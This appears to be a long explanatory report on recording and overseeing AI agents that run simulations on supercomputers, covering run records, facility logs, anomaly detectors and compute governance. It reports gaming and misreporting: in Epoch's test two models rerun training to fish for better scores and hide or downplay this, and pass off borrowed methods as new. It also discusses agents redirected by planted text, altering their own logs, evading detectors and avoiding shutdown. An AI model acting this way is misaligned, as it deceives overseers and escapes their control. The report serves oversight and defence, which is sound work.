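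Those tests involved no AI agents, but the 40-day plant study at Oak Ridge did. Rosendo and colleagues recorded every agent decision, model exchange and job in that study, and report that this added less than 1% to the running time. A percentage can look small when a workflow spends much of its time waiting for a model. Neither figure includes storage or the labour of adding the markers. According to *ProvCards* (2026), detailed records require organisational effort as well as computing.

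Gaps in the record are a bigger problem than speed. Flowcept records only what passes through a marker, a wrapper or software it knows how to watch, so it may miss a command that the chemist's harness runs in a terminal. The plant study avoided part of this problem by sending every request to a language model through one gateway. Rosendo and colleagues point out that recording these requests therefore didn't depend on each programmer remembering to add recording code.

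Keeping the only record in the agent's own program is also risky. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant whose software keeps the record instead of the agent. The software adds a line to a log for every action and never changes earlier lines. Each line in this kind of log includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents and the line before, so if an old line is edited, the hashes no longer match. However, the log is in the project folder, and a program that could write there might recompute all the hashes, so somebody should keep a copy of the latest hash where the agent can't reach it.

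A central database is little help to a collaborator who has only the output file. *TRACEs* (2026) therefore runs a small program beside each task on the compute node and embeds the record in the file.

Flowcept is due to become the Genesis platform's provenance service, so projects would not each have to install their own. Many projects would then depend on one service, and Rosendo and colleagues warn that nobody can answer a provenance question while it is down.

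### The agent run record

The Genesis Mission's working meeting on agents, which also proposed the four levels of autonomy, recommended that every serious run leave an "Agent Run Record" with eight groups of fields. The last column applies them to the melting simulations.

| Group | What it includes | In the chemist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Run number, project, user, environment | The chemist, `chem042` and the machine |
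| Inputs and constraints | Task, data, budgets, approval points | The request for three temperatures and a cap of 20 node-hours |
| Configuration | Versions of the model, agent software, prompts and skills | The model, the harness and the instruction files it loaded |
| Plans and decisions | Revisions, reasons, reviewers' comments | The choice of 280, 300 and 320 kelvin |
| Tool and workflow events | Calls, arguments, errors, retries, job states | Three `sbatch` commands, a crash at 320 kelvin and a resubmission |
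| Human interventions | Approvals, corrections, vetoes | The chemist's approval of each submission |
| Artifacts | Code, data, saved states, figures, reports | The scripts, raw output and plot |
| Evaluation and outcome | Measurements, acceptance or rejection | A comparison with a measured melting point |

The record would show who approved a step and whether anyone accepted the result, information that a log of commands leaves out. But the slides list topics for the record without specifying a file format, so two laboratories could both comply and still be unable to read each other's records. *K-Dense BYOK* cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what an agent run should record.

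The list also doesn't explicitly mention the simulation program's version, which matters at least as much here as the prompt's version. The slides don't define a "serious" run either. A quick test can end up in a published figure, so it would be safer to record everything by default and delete what turns out not to matter.

### Tracing one value in the plot

Say the plot shows that 62% of the crystal had melted at 300 kelvin. With good records, the chemist can trace that value back in seven steps:

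1. **The plot.** Its record names the script that drew it and the table of results the script read.
2. **The analysis script.** The saved version shows that 62% is the average over the second half of the simulation.
3. **The job.** The raw output came from the Slurm job `melt_300K`, which ran on two nodes for an hour and a half. The job script set the temperature.
4. **The input file.** The job read `melt.in`, which sets the number of atoms and a time step of 1 femtosecond. The time step is how far the program moves the atoms forward in time at each calculation.
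5. **The software version.** The job ran a particular build of the program `simulate`, with a known code version and compiler.
6. **The agent's decision.** In a saved response, the model proposed 280, 300 and 320 kelvin because an old script in the directory used 300.
7. **The human request.** The chemist typed "run this simulation at three temperatures".

In PROV's terms, the plot, scripts and input file are entities. The plotting, analysis, job and model call are activities, and the chemist and the AI agent are agents.

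A single unrecorded step can make a result impossible to trace. If the agent calculated the average with a command that nobody saved, the chemist has the plot and the raw output but can't show how the agent got from the output to the plot.

A log can also be hard to follow even when it contains every link. In a physics task described in *AgentTrails* (2026), related tool calls were far apart in the log, and the tools' long responses obscured what each number was for. The paper's software rebuilds the graph of which number was used in which calculation.

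### Changing one setting

Now suppose the agent had doubled the time step to 2 femtoseconds to cover more simulated time. It kept the number of steps the same, so the job took just as long. The plot would now show 57% melted at 300 kelvin.

| Record | What it reveals about the change |
|---|---|
| The plot | A different value, with nothing to explain it |
| Slurm's accounting record | Nothing, because the job's name, nodes and running time are the same |
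| The job script | Nothing, because the time step is in the input file |
| A hash of the input file | The file changed, but not how |
| A saved copy of the input file | The new time step |
| Flowcept's record of the job | The new time step, if the developer included it among the recorded inputs |
| The harness's log | The edit, when it happened and any reason the model gave |

When the software saves the copy also matters. If the agent edits the input file while the job is queued, a copy made at submission will show 1 femtosecond for a job that used 2. Software that runs on the compute node, as in *TRACEs*, is more likely to save what the job read.

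None of these records shows whether 2 femtoseconds is too long. That depends on how fast the atoms vibrate, which the chemist has to know or test.

### What a complete record can't settle

A calculation can be bad even if its record is perfect. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (Pham and Hy, 2026) notes that workflow software can correctly run an analysis that doesn't suit the question. The paper reviews 109 biology systems that are agentic or close to it, and finds that planning and execution have advanced faster than provenance, replay and scientific testing.

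In the plant study, the agent drew a conclusion that went further than its data. It listed the five plants with the largest leaf area and reported that the top plant, which had received nickel, was "well above the control plants" and therefore tolerated nickel well. That plant's leaf area was 110.23 square millimetres, but two of the other four plants had received no nickel, and theirs were 108.26 and 107.22.

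The claim might be true of the average untreated plant, but the list doesn't give that average. The list also has no untreated plant of the winner's genetic type, so it can't show how much nickel affected that type. Even if every number traced back correctly to an image on Frontier, the conclusion wouldn't follow from those numbers.

Rosendo and colleagues offer a check in which a scientist asks a model to compare a report with its provenance card, a summary of the recorded inputs, settings, software versions and outputs. They acknowledge that a model has blind spots when it reviews its own work.

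A model can also misread the record. In the Frontier ethanol test by Souza and colleagues, a scientist asked how many atoms the original molecule had. The agent added up the atoms in all the molecules and fragments and answered 81, when ethanol has nine. It also reported one energy with the correct value but the wrong unit. The answers came from GPT-4, and newer models may do better, but anyone who relies on such an answer should still check it against the record.

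The agent's reasons are harder to establish than its actions. PROV-AGENT directs users to the model's response for the reasoning behind a decision. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that logs record actions and outputs but not why an agent made a choice. A saved response proves only what the model wrote. For example, the model might have picked 300 kelvin because that temperature is common in its training data, then cited the old script to justify the choice.

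The chemist could test the agent's stated reason by repeating the request many times without the old script. This often isn't worth the trouble, because a reviewer can judge whether 300 kelvin is a sensible temperature without knowing why the agent chose it. The reason matters more if the agent dropped a run or changed a setting after seeing the results.

### When two correct runs disagree

A rerun can give a different number even when there is no error. Computers usually keep about 16 significant digits in scientific calculations, so the order of additions can change the answer. For example, a program that adds 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracts 10¹⁶ gets 0, but one that subtracts first and then adds 1 gets 1.

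A parallel program combines numbers from many processors, sometimes in whatever order they arrive, so two correct runs can differ in the last digits. In a simulation of moving atoms, those differences grow until the atoms follow quite different paths. The averages should still agree within their statistical error.

The chemist therefore has to know how much the melted fraction normally varies. If it varies by about four percentage points from run to run, a fall from 62% to 57% could be chance. A rerun might not expose the doubled time step, but comparing the two input files would show it immediately.

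Rerunning the agent adds more variation than rerunning its saved commands. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) lists random sampling, model updates and interactions with tools among the causes. The chemist should repeat the saved commands to check the published number. Giving a fresh agent the original request tests whether the result depends on choices the first agent made.

A quantum chemistry test shows how much those choices can matter. In *El Agente Gráfico*, Bai, Aldossary and colleagues (2026) restricted agents to approved sequences of calculation steps and gave them six university-level exercises at two levels of difficulty, ten times each. With GPT-5, the average numerical score was nearly 99%. The chance that at least one of three runs fully succeeded was also 99%, but the chance that all three did was 54%.

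### Which check catches which problem?

No single check covers everything that could be wrong with the 62%.

| Possible problem | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A file or setting changed between runs | Fix the inputs: repeat the run from saved copies of the input, code and software | A setting that was wrong from the start |
| The analysis or plot is wrong | Recalculate the value from the raw output with a separately written script | An error in the simulation |
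| The simulation program has a bug | Run the same problem in an independent program | An assumption that both programs share |
| The calculation breaks the laws of physics | Test physical constraints, such as whether the total energy of an isolated system stays nearly constant | A wrong answer that obeys them |
| The method doesn't suit the question, or the conclusion goes too far | Ask an expert who can see the code and data | Anything the expert has no time to examine |
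| Parallel runs differ slightly | Compare averages from several runs, with their statistical errors | An error smaller than the normal variation |

Energy conservation is a good test for the doubled time step, because the total energy tends to drift when the step is too long. Recalculating from the raw output usually requires the least computation of the listed checks, since it needs no new simulation. The chemist shouldn't leave this recalculation to the same agent in the same session, as the agent may repeat its misunderstanding.

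It took an expert to catch an error in one brain-imaging project. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a system that can save a plan before an analysis begins. The plan includes the question, the permitted methods and the criteria for success, and a hash makes later changes detectable. When the analysis ends, the system records which claims passed which checks.

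In one project, the agent tested whether schizophrenia affects connections between brain networks more than connections within them. Because of a server fault, the system fell back on a general-purpose coding agent. That agent counted any statistically significant difference as support, even one in the opposite direction, so the evidence looked almost unanimous.

The automated review missed this, but a person who inspected the code and results found it. After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. All 12 came from the same two of the four statistical methods. Chen and colleagues then added an automatic check on the direction of an effect. The researchers had written down their hypotheses but hadn't sealed them in the system beforehand, so this case doesn't test the sealed plans.

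Links to sources need checking too. In another test, judges looked for the evidence that AI models cited for their claims. Brain Researcher raised the share of claims for which the judges could find the evidence and considered it supportive from 4.6% to 22.0%. Most of the evidence that failed this check was real but off-topic.

### How reliable is research by agents?

Agents do much better on exercises with known answers than on complete pieces of research. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested twelve models on 97 scientific workflows. According to *Apodex 1.1* (2026), the developers' report on one of those models, the tasks included molecular simulation and computational chemistry. The agents had to deliver code, data, figures and a report that agreed with one another. Even GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 earned full credit on only 20.6% of the tasks. Full credit is a strict standard, so many of the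 other attempts may have been partly right. But a figure that disagrees with its data is a serious fault in a paper.

Research can also be reproducible without being good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credits for GPUs. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering, and their code included a single script to reproduce every result.

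The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned the promising ones too early, and presented weak negative results as findings. Rerunning the script would have confirmed the papers' numbers without revealing these flaws.

Automated reviewers noticed many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything, because there was no good paper to compare with the bad ones. The study also covers only two questions, and the human reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failures.

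Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, but Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, did find misleading reports. Owen and Bye (2026) summarise Epoch's October test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a language model, and Epoch compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

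Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The write-ups also presented methods as new when the models' reasoning showed that they had borrowed them.

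The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, which may explain why only one found this. Epoch gave agents a score to beat, which they could try to game.

Epoch also tested whether agents could reproduce the human method once they had access to it. Fable 5 received the text of the paper and still fell short of the published score. Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training, tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. GPT-6 Astra did best with a partial reimplementation, but didn't mention where the idea came from. The test covered only one difficult paper on AI training, so it is weak evidence about whether agents can repeat a chemistry simulation when the original code and input files are available.

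Variation between repeated runs could also affect the melting study. If the melted fraction varies by four percentage points from run to run, the highest of ten runs will be about six points above the average. An agent could report only that run, with an accurate record of its input file, software and job. The chemist would have to see the other nine runs to know that the value was misleading, so the project's records should include the runs left out of the plot.

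## What do a supercomputer's logs show about an agent?

The records used to trace a scientific result mostly come from the harness or from software that a research group chose to install. If the chemist's agent ran without that software, or altered its own log, staff would have to rely on what the facility collects about every user. Those records are good evidence of which account used which nodes, for how long and how heavily, but they contain almost nothing about why.

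### What a facility records

| Record | What it measures | How finely | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins | Account, time and network address | One entry per login | Administrators | The facility decides |
| Slurm accounting | Project, nodes, times, outcome | One entry per job, plus one per program launched inside it | Every user, unless the site restricts it | Indefinitely, unless the site sets a limit |
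| Job scripts | The text the user submitted | One copy per job, if the site turns this on | Depends on site settings | As long as the job record, or less |
| XALT | Programs and libraries a job starts | One entry per program | The facility decides | The facility decides |
| Darshan | A program's reading and writing of files | Totals for each job, or every operation in a detailed mode | The user, and the user's group if the site allows it | The facility decides |
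| Network counters | Amount of data entering and leaving a node | Totals for each job, if the site turns this on | Same as Slurm accounting | Same as Slurm accounting |
| LDMS on Perlmutter | GPU activity, memory, temperature and energy | Every 10 seconds | Mainly staff | The facility decides |
| Power and cooling sensors | Watts, fan speed, air temperature | Every second to every minute | Mainly staff | The facility decides |

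Sign-in records show little about an agent that starts inside a session the chemist has already opened. They are more useful when an outside company hosts the agent, because the connection may come from the company's network address instead of the chemist's.

Slurm's accounting database is the fullest of these records. *An LLM-enabled Workflow for Understanding and Evolving HPC Scheduling Practices* (Borch, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) uses entries for more than 1.5 million jobs on Frontier and 18 million steps, the separate programs launched inside those jobs. According to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, Slurm measures energy, network traffic and file traffic for a whole node, so these figures are accurate for a job only if no other job shared the node.

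Darshan records how a program uses files. NERSC's compilers add it to programs automatically, but users can switch it off and rebuild. It normally writes its log when the job ends, so staff can't use it to watch a job in progress. The detailed mode records the position, size and timing of each read and write, but at NERSC users have to turn it on themselves in their job scripts. If the agent opened a colleague's file with an ordinary command on a login node, Darshan would normally record nothing.

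LDMS, the Lightweight Distributed Metric Service, collects hardware readings from every compute node. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used a month of its GPU readings from Perlmutter. Each reading includes a time, a node and a GPU but no job number, so they used Slurm's start and end times to match readings to jobs. This works on Perlmutter because a GPU job gets all four of a node's GPUs even if it asked for fewer. The method couldn't tell two users apart on a shared node.

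Cankur and colleagues also dropped jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs that barely used their GPUs. Those filters make sense in a study of performance, but they would remove the failed runs of an agent that keeps resubmitting a job that crashes immediately.

### One job's record, field by field

Suppose staff use `sacct` to look up the chemist's simulation at 300 kelvin. The field names below come from SchedMD's *sacct*, and the values are invented.

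| Field | Value | What staff learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, Account | `chemist`, `chem042` | Whose permissions and which allocation the job used | Whether the chemist or the agent submitted it |
| JobName | `melt_300K` | The label on the job | Whether the simulation ran at 300 kelvin |
| Submit, Start, End | 14:02:07, 14:31:40, 16:01:40 | The job waited about half an hour and ran for an hour and a half | When the chemist made the request |
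| AllocNodes, Timelimit | 2, three hours | The job used 3 node-hours, half of what it could have used | Who decided on two nodes |
| State, ExitCode | COMPLETED, 0:0 | The script ended without reporting an error | Whether the result is right |
| Restarts | 0 | Slurm never restarted the job | Whether the job repeats one that failed |
| ConsumedEnergy | 10.8 million joules | Each node drew 1,000 watts on average | What it was calculating |
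| WorkDir, SubmitLine | The melting directory, `sbatch melt_300K.sh` | The exact command and where the job ran | What led to the command |
| Comment, AdminComment | Empty | Nothing | Anything a label could have recorded |

Slurm has no standard field for the prompt, the model, the harness or the reason for submitting the job. The restart count can also be misleading. When the agent fixes the crashed run at 320 kelvin and submits it again, Slurm gives it a new job number and a restart count of zero. To link the two jobs, staff would have to notice that they had the same name and directory.

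If all three simulations entered the queue within a second, a program probably submitted them, but the timing doesn't show whether that program was an AI agent or a three-line script without AI.

The saved job script would confirm the temperature, because the chemist's script sets it in the line that starts the simulation. *Classification of HPC Job Power Consumption Using a Rich Feature Set* takes the names of software, modules and Python environments from job scripts because ordinary job records lack them. Slurm can also save the environment, a list of settings that the job inherits from the session that submitted it. If one of those settings identifies a harness, staff could tell that an agent was involved. But the environment can contain passwords and keys, which is a good reason for a site to leave this option off.

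### What staff would see if an agent were redirected

Now suppose that planted text leads the agent to read the battery project's files and charge a 64-node job to `batt017`. Li compares six kinds of existing control with the information that staff would need to recognise this. Applied to the chemist, the comparison looks like this:

| Control | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
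| Login checks | The chemist signed in | Whether a later command came from the chemist's request or the planted text |
| File permissions | The chemist may read the battery data | Whether the melting task required it |
| Accounting and quotas | The chemist's account used 128 of the battery project's node-hours | Whether the chemist wanted that job |
| Separation of users | Other users couldn't interfere with the session | Whether something redirected the agent within the session |
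| File and network auditing | Data moved through a channel that staff watch | Whether the agent disclosed data in a normal request to its model's provider |
| A log of the agent's actions | The agent chose these commands | Whether it was following the task or the planted text |

So even a complete list of the agent's commands isn't enough. Li argues that staff can't reconstruct the task after an incident unless the agent's software recorded it and linked it to what the agent did next. The software should also record where each piece of text came from. Staff could then see that the agent turned to the battery project just after reading a job log rather than a message from the chemist. That would be strong evidence of redirection, though the order of events doesn't prove that the log caused the change.

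Staff can still start an investigation from ordinary records. If an agent that studies melting charges a job to a battery project, that is odd enough for staff to ask the chemist, who will usually know the answer. But somebody must first notice the job among thousands of others.

### Recognising a job from its telemetry

One way to notice is to look for jobs that don't fit their project, such as cryptocurrency mining charged to the melting allocation. Much of the research on this uses *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021), a public collection of logs from a working cluster at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides labels for 3,430 jobs from the collection, each of which trained one of 26 kinds of neural network. The challenge was to identify the network from about a minute of seven GPU readings, such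 as power, temperature and memory use.

The best method reduced each minute to 28 numbers that describe how the readings rise and fall together, then classified them with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right 93.0% of the time on a minute from the middle of the job. On the first minute, the best version of the random forest was right only 83.2% of the time, possibly because most networks start by loading data similarly. The classifier could also assign only 26 labels, but a facility runs programs that nobody has labelled.

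Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, studied a wider range of work but asked only whether a GPU was training an AI model. They recorded nine readings a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The runs included AI training, chatbots answering questions, scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time using 30 seconds of readings. It mistook other work for training in 3.06% of cases.

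Those nine readings came from each GPU once a second. Perlmutter's GPU readings come every 10 seconds, so a 30-second window would hold three samples instead of 30, and the classifier might do worse with so few.

More fundamentally, an unusual type of job may be legitimate. The battery project, for example, may have a good reason to train a model. A redirected agent might also run the group's usual simulation program, so its job would look normal. *Minos (2026)* sorts scientific programs as well as AI models by the pattern of their GPU power spikes, but two runs of the same program could have similar patterns even if nobody wanted the second one.

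Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a machine and flags departures from it. The survey *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems? (2026)* groups anomaly detection with fault detection, and the detectors are mostly built to find broken equipment.

*INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a recent example, a system tested on 79 days of records from a 118-node cluster. It looks for unusual readings, checks whether the running job explains them and tests whether they make physical sense. For example, a node that heats up while idle probably has a fault. In the last 12 days, which the researchers had set aside for testing, 91.3% of the system's alerts matched a fault, and it caught 80.5% of the faults. Only 59.9% of the alerts from Prodigy, an earlier detector, matched a fault.

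This design would miss most misbehaving agents because it deliberately filters out anything that can be attributed to a job. When one job pushed a GPU node from 690 watts to bursts of about 915, the system correctly raised no alert. A pointless job run by an agent would look just as normal. The system also uses the complete record of an episode to classify it, and Kadel and colleagues didn't measure how quickly an alert would reach staff.

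One of its rules flags nodes that a job has reserved but left idle for half an hour, which could catch an agent that requests 200 nodes and uses two. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany (2024)* describes a centre whose dashboards already flag jobs that reserve GPU nodes without using the GPUs. At many of the centres the paper covers, though, staff still found faulty jobs by looking through the data themselves.

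### Why a small error rate can bury staff in alerts

After their filtering, Cankur and colleagues had 75,703 GPU jobs from one month on Perlmutter. Suppose that redirected agents had submitted 20 of them, and that a detector would catch 19 of the 20. The usefulness of its alerts would then depend almost entirely on how often it flagged innocent jobs:

| Innocent jobs flagged | False alerts in the month | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
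|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,270 | 19 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 757 | 19 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 76 | 19 | 20% |
| 0.025% | 19 | 19 | 50% |

If the detector flagged 1% of innocent jobs, staff would get about 25 alerts a day, and roughly one in 41 would be real. If each took 15 minutes to check, the month's alerts would take 194 hours, more than a full-time job for one person. Staff would probably start dismissing them, much as users dismiss approval prompts. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one innocent job in 4,000.

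No published detector has been tested on redirected agents in this way, and the figure of 20 is only a guess. If such jobs are rarer, an even smaller share of alerts would be real.

Checking a job repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. The chemist's 90-minute simulation contains 180 windows of 30 seconds. If each window had Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9694¹⁸⁰, or 99.6%. Errors within one job are probably related, so the true figure would be lower, but a facility would still need to judge the job as a whole.

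Kadel and colleagues' figure of 91.3% correct alerts also depends on how common faults are. Of the 169 faults in their test, operators had recorded 29 and the researchers had added the other 140 to the data. If the test had included only the 29 real faults and produced the same number of false alerts, about 64% of alerts would have been correct, assuming that the system catches both kinds of fault equally well. Staff can choose a stricter setting, which raised the share of correct alerts to 97.9% in the test but missed many more faults.

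### Labels, run identifiers and protected copies

Labelling the jobs that agents submit would give staff fewer jobs to search. If 2,000 of the month's jobs carried this label, including all 20 bad ones, a detector that flags 1% of harmless jobs would produce about 20 false alerts alongside the 19 real ones.

The label has to come from something the agent doesn't control, or a redirected agent could leave it off. Slurm's Comment field is a poor place for it because a site may not store that field and Slurm has commands for changing it later. SystemComment is better because Slurm always stores it. According to SchedMD, a plugin usually fills it in and only an administrator can change it. A gateway that checks an agent's token could supply the agent's name and a run identifier, a unique number for that piece of work. Agents that submit jobs through the chemist's ordinary login would still go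 unlabelled.

If the harness saved the same identifier with the chemist's request and the model's name, staff could trace a spike in GPU power to the job on that node, then to the agent's run, and finally to the chemist's request to "run this simulation at three temperatures".

The agent may be able to change the harness's log, so the harness could send each entry straight to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the chemist's account edit or delete old ones. This protects entries only after they arrive. An agent that controlled the harness could still send false entries, so staff should compare the entries with Slurm's records, which an ordinary user can't freely rewrite.

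The records also have to last long enough. According to ManKier's *slurmdbd.conf*, a copy of the manual for Slurm's database, Slurm keeps job records forever unless the site sets a limit. If the site does, Slurm by default deletes old records without archiving them. A site that turns archiving on should also choose the archive's location, because the default is `/tmp`, a directory for temporary files.

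Saved job scripts used to accumulate in the database and threaten to slow it down. Nielsen points out in *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05* that a 2026 version of Slurm lets sites delete old scripts and environments while keeping the job records. Sites that do this lose the most informative part of the record first. The harness's log could disappear sooner. OLCF makes files on its scratch storage eligible for deletion 90 days after anyone last used them, so a log there might be gone before an investigation begins.

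### Who may look at the records?

Facilities can have broad rights to monitor their users. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) tells users that they have "no expectation of privacy" on its systems. UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge for the Department of Energy, may monitor all activity there, read any file or email, and pass what it finds to investigators, without notice or consent. These rights last while a user has access and for three years afterwards. The policy doesn't specify how long OLCF keeps its logs, so they may be deleted before these rights expire.

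By default, Slurm also lets all users see each other's job records, although a site can restrict this. A job name or directory could reveal an unpublished compound. The SubmitLine field is riskier because it keeps the full command, including any access token the agent put there, until somebody removes it.

GPU readings are less sensitive. Rahman and Tajdari note that the readings don't expose a model's weights or training data. But Tang and colleagues could usually tell from similar readings which kind of network a job was training. MIT removed or anonymised identifying information before it published its logs.

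A harness's log is the most sensitive record, because it can include unpublished ideas, the contents of files and the chemist's half-formed questions. A facility could keep only the run identifier, the agent, the model and a short statement of the task for as long as it keeps the job record. The research group would keep the full log and hand it over if something went wrong. OLCF already has the right to read a log stored on its own machines, but if the harness ran on the chemist's laptop, staff would probably have to ask for the log.

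## Could facility logs help to oversee advanced AI?

A facility keeps logs to find out what happened on its own machine. Some AI governance researchers want to use similar records to show governments who is training or running the most powerful AI models.

Supervising an agent requires different evidence from detecting the training of a powerful model. Staff supervising the chemist's agent need to know what the chemist asked for, and the agent may use as little computing as the nine node-hours of the melting runs. Staff looking for someone training a powerful model can start with enormous jobs and ask about their purpose later. Running finished models on a large scale is an intermediate case, because thousands of agents can together use a lot of computing even though no one is training a model.

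### Computing providers as a point of oversight

Researchers call this idea compute governance, where "compute" means computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why hardware is easier to govern than data, algorithms and finished models, which people can easily copy. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. The chips' owner can measure their use and refuse access, and only a few companies can make them.

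*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for inspectors to check that a developer had followed rules on training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save part of the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The developer would keep a transcript of the training data, settings and intermediate versions. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the transcript could have produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

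Shavit's design relies on saved copies of a model's weights, which a supercomputer's ordinary logs don't contain. It is meant to withstand cheating by a government's hackers without revealing the model to the inspectors, but Shavit presented it as a set of unsolved problems, not a finished system.

The proposal in Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, is closer to what a facility could do today. It would give companies that supply computing four roles in overseeing AI, much as banks help to detect money laundering. Heim and colleagues had commercial data centres in mind, but a public facility already does part of each job:

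| Role | What the provider would do | What a supercomputing facility already has |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Login checks and separation between users |
| Record keeper | Record who used how much computing | Slurm accounting |
| Verifier | Check who customers are, what kind of work they run and how much computing it takes | Identity checks, approved project descriptions and telemetry |
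| Enforcer | Cut off customers who break the rules | The power to cancel jobs and disable accounts |

Facility staff can compare what a project does with the purpose they approved. This gives them an advantage over cloud companies, which usually rent out machines without asking what they are for.

By 2026, some of this work had shifted from training to agents. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) calls for complete, unalterable records of agents' actions, reasoning and tool calls. It also warns that agents may soon be able to install themselves on outside machines, pay for their own hosting and avoid shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that responsibility for agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, none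 of which can make agents safe alone.

Facility logs can help detect a dangerous model only if the activity needs a lot of computing, happens on machines the facility can monitor, and is distinguishable from other work in the logs. Someone must also be able to act in time.

### Does a dangerous model need a lot of computing?

Several governments have used compute thresholds, which apply extra rules to a model if its training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls such thresholds simple but imprecise. Regulators can use them to identify models that may be dangerous and require tests, reports and incident monitoring.

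In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised this approach, arguing that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. They can train a small model on a large one's answers, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. A specialised model may be dangerous even if training it took little computing. Sastry and colleagues accept this last point and say that governments need other policies for such models.

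A model can also become more capable after training if its user lets it compute for longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it, although an old model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more computing. But a threshold that counted this computing would depend on how people used the model, which nobody knows at the end of training.

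Defenders of thresholds mostly agree that computing is a poor measure of risk, but see more limited uses for it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes thresholds as one tool among many and recommends combining them with tests of what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues against letting thresholds directly determine high-stakes decisions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register large models places little burden on them and gives governments much more information about who is building such models.

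This reply justifies using a threshold for registration, but not treating everything below it as safe. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A regulator could struggle to examine that many models closely.

Training thresholds are almost useless for supervising agents. In the Aurora test that Corley described, a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) processed 1.4 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per parameter per token, so the test took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. The test occupied 2,048 nodes, yet its operation count was about half a million times below the 10²⁶ threshold.

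### How much of Frontier would a large training run take?

Frontier's 9,856 compute nodes contain 39,424 accelerators. AMD, which makes the accelerators, rates each at 383 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use to train AI models. The machine's peak is therefore about 1.51 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

No training run reaches the peak, because chips are sometimes idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. At 35% of the peak, Frontier would perform 5.3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second and take about 219 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. An older count of 9,472 nodes gives a peak of 1.45 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and a run of 228 days. The assumed efficiency matters more than the node count, since the run would take 170 days at 45% and 256 days at 30%.

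| Operations | What they correspond to | Time on all of Frontier | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10²³ | The most a 100,000-node-hour project could do | 10 hours | 100,000 |
| 10²⁴ | Fine-tuning that takes 1% of a 10²⁶ training run | 2.2 days | 520,000 |
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ | An estimate for the Swiss model Apertus | 14 days | 3.3 million |
| 10²⁵ | The EU threshold | 22 days | 5.2 million |
| 10²⁶ | The 2023 US threshold | 219 days | 52 million |

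Nobody could do the last of these unnoticed, because it would take 60% of Frontier's annual computing capacity and thousands of other researchers would ask why they had lost computing time. An agent that took over a typical project's award couldn't train a model anywhere near either threshold.

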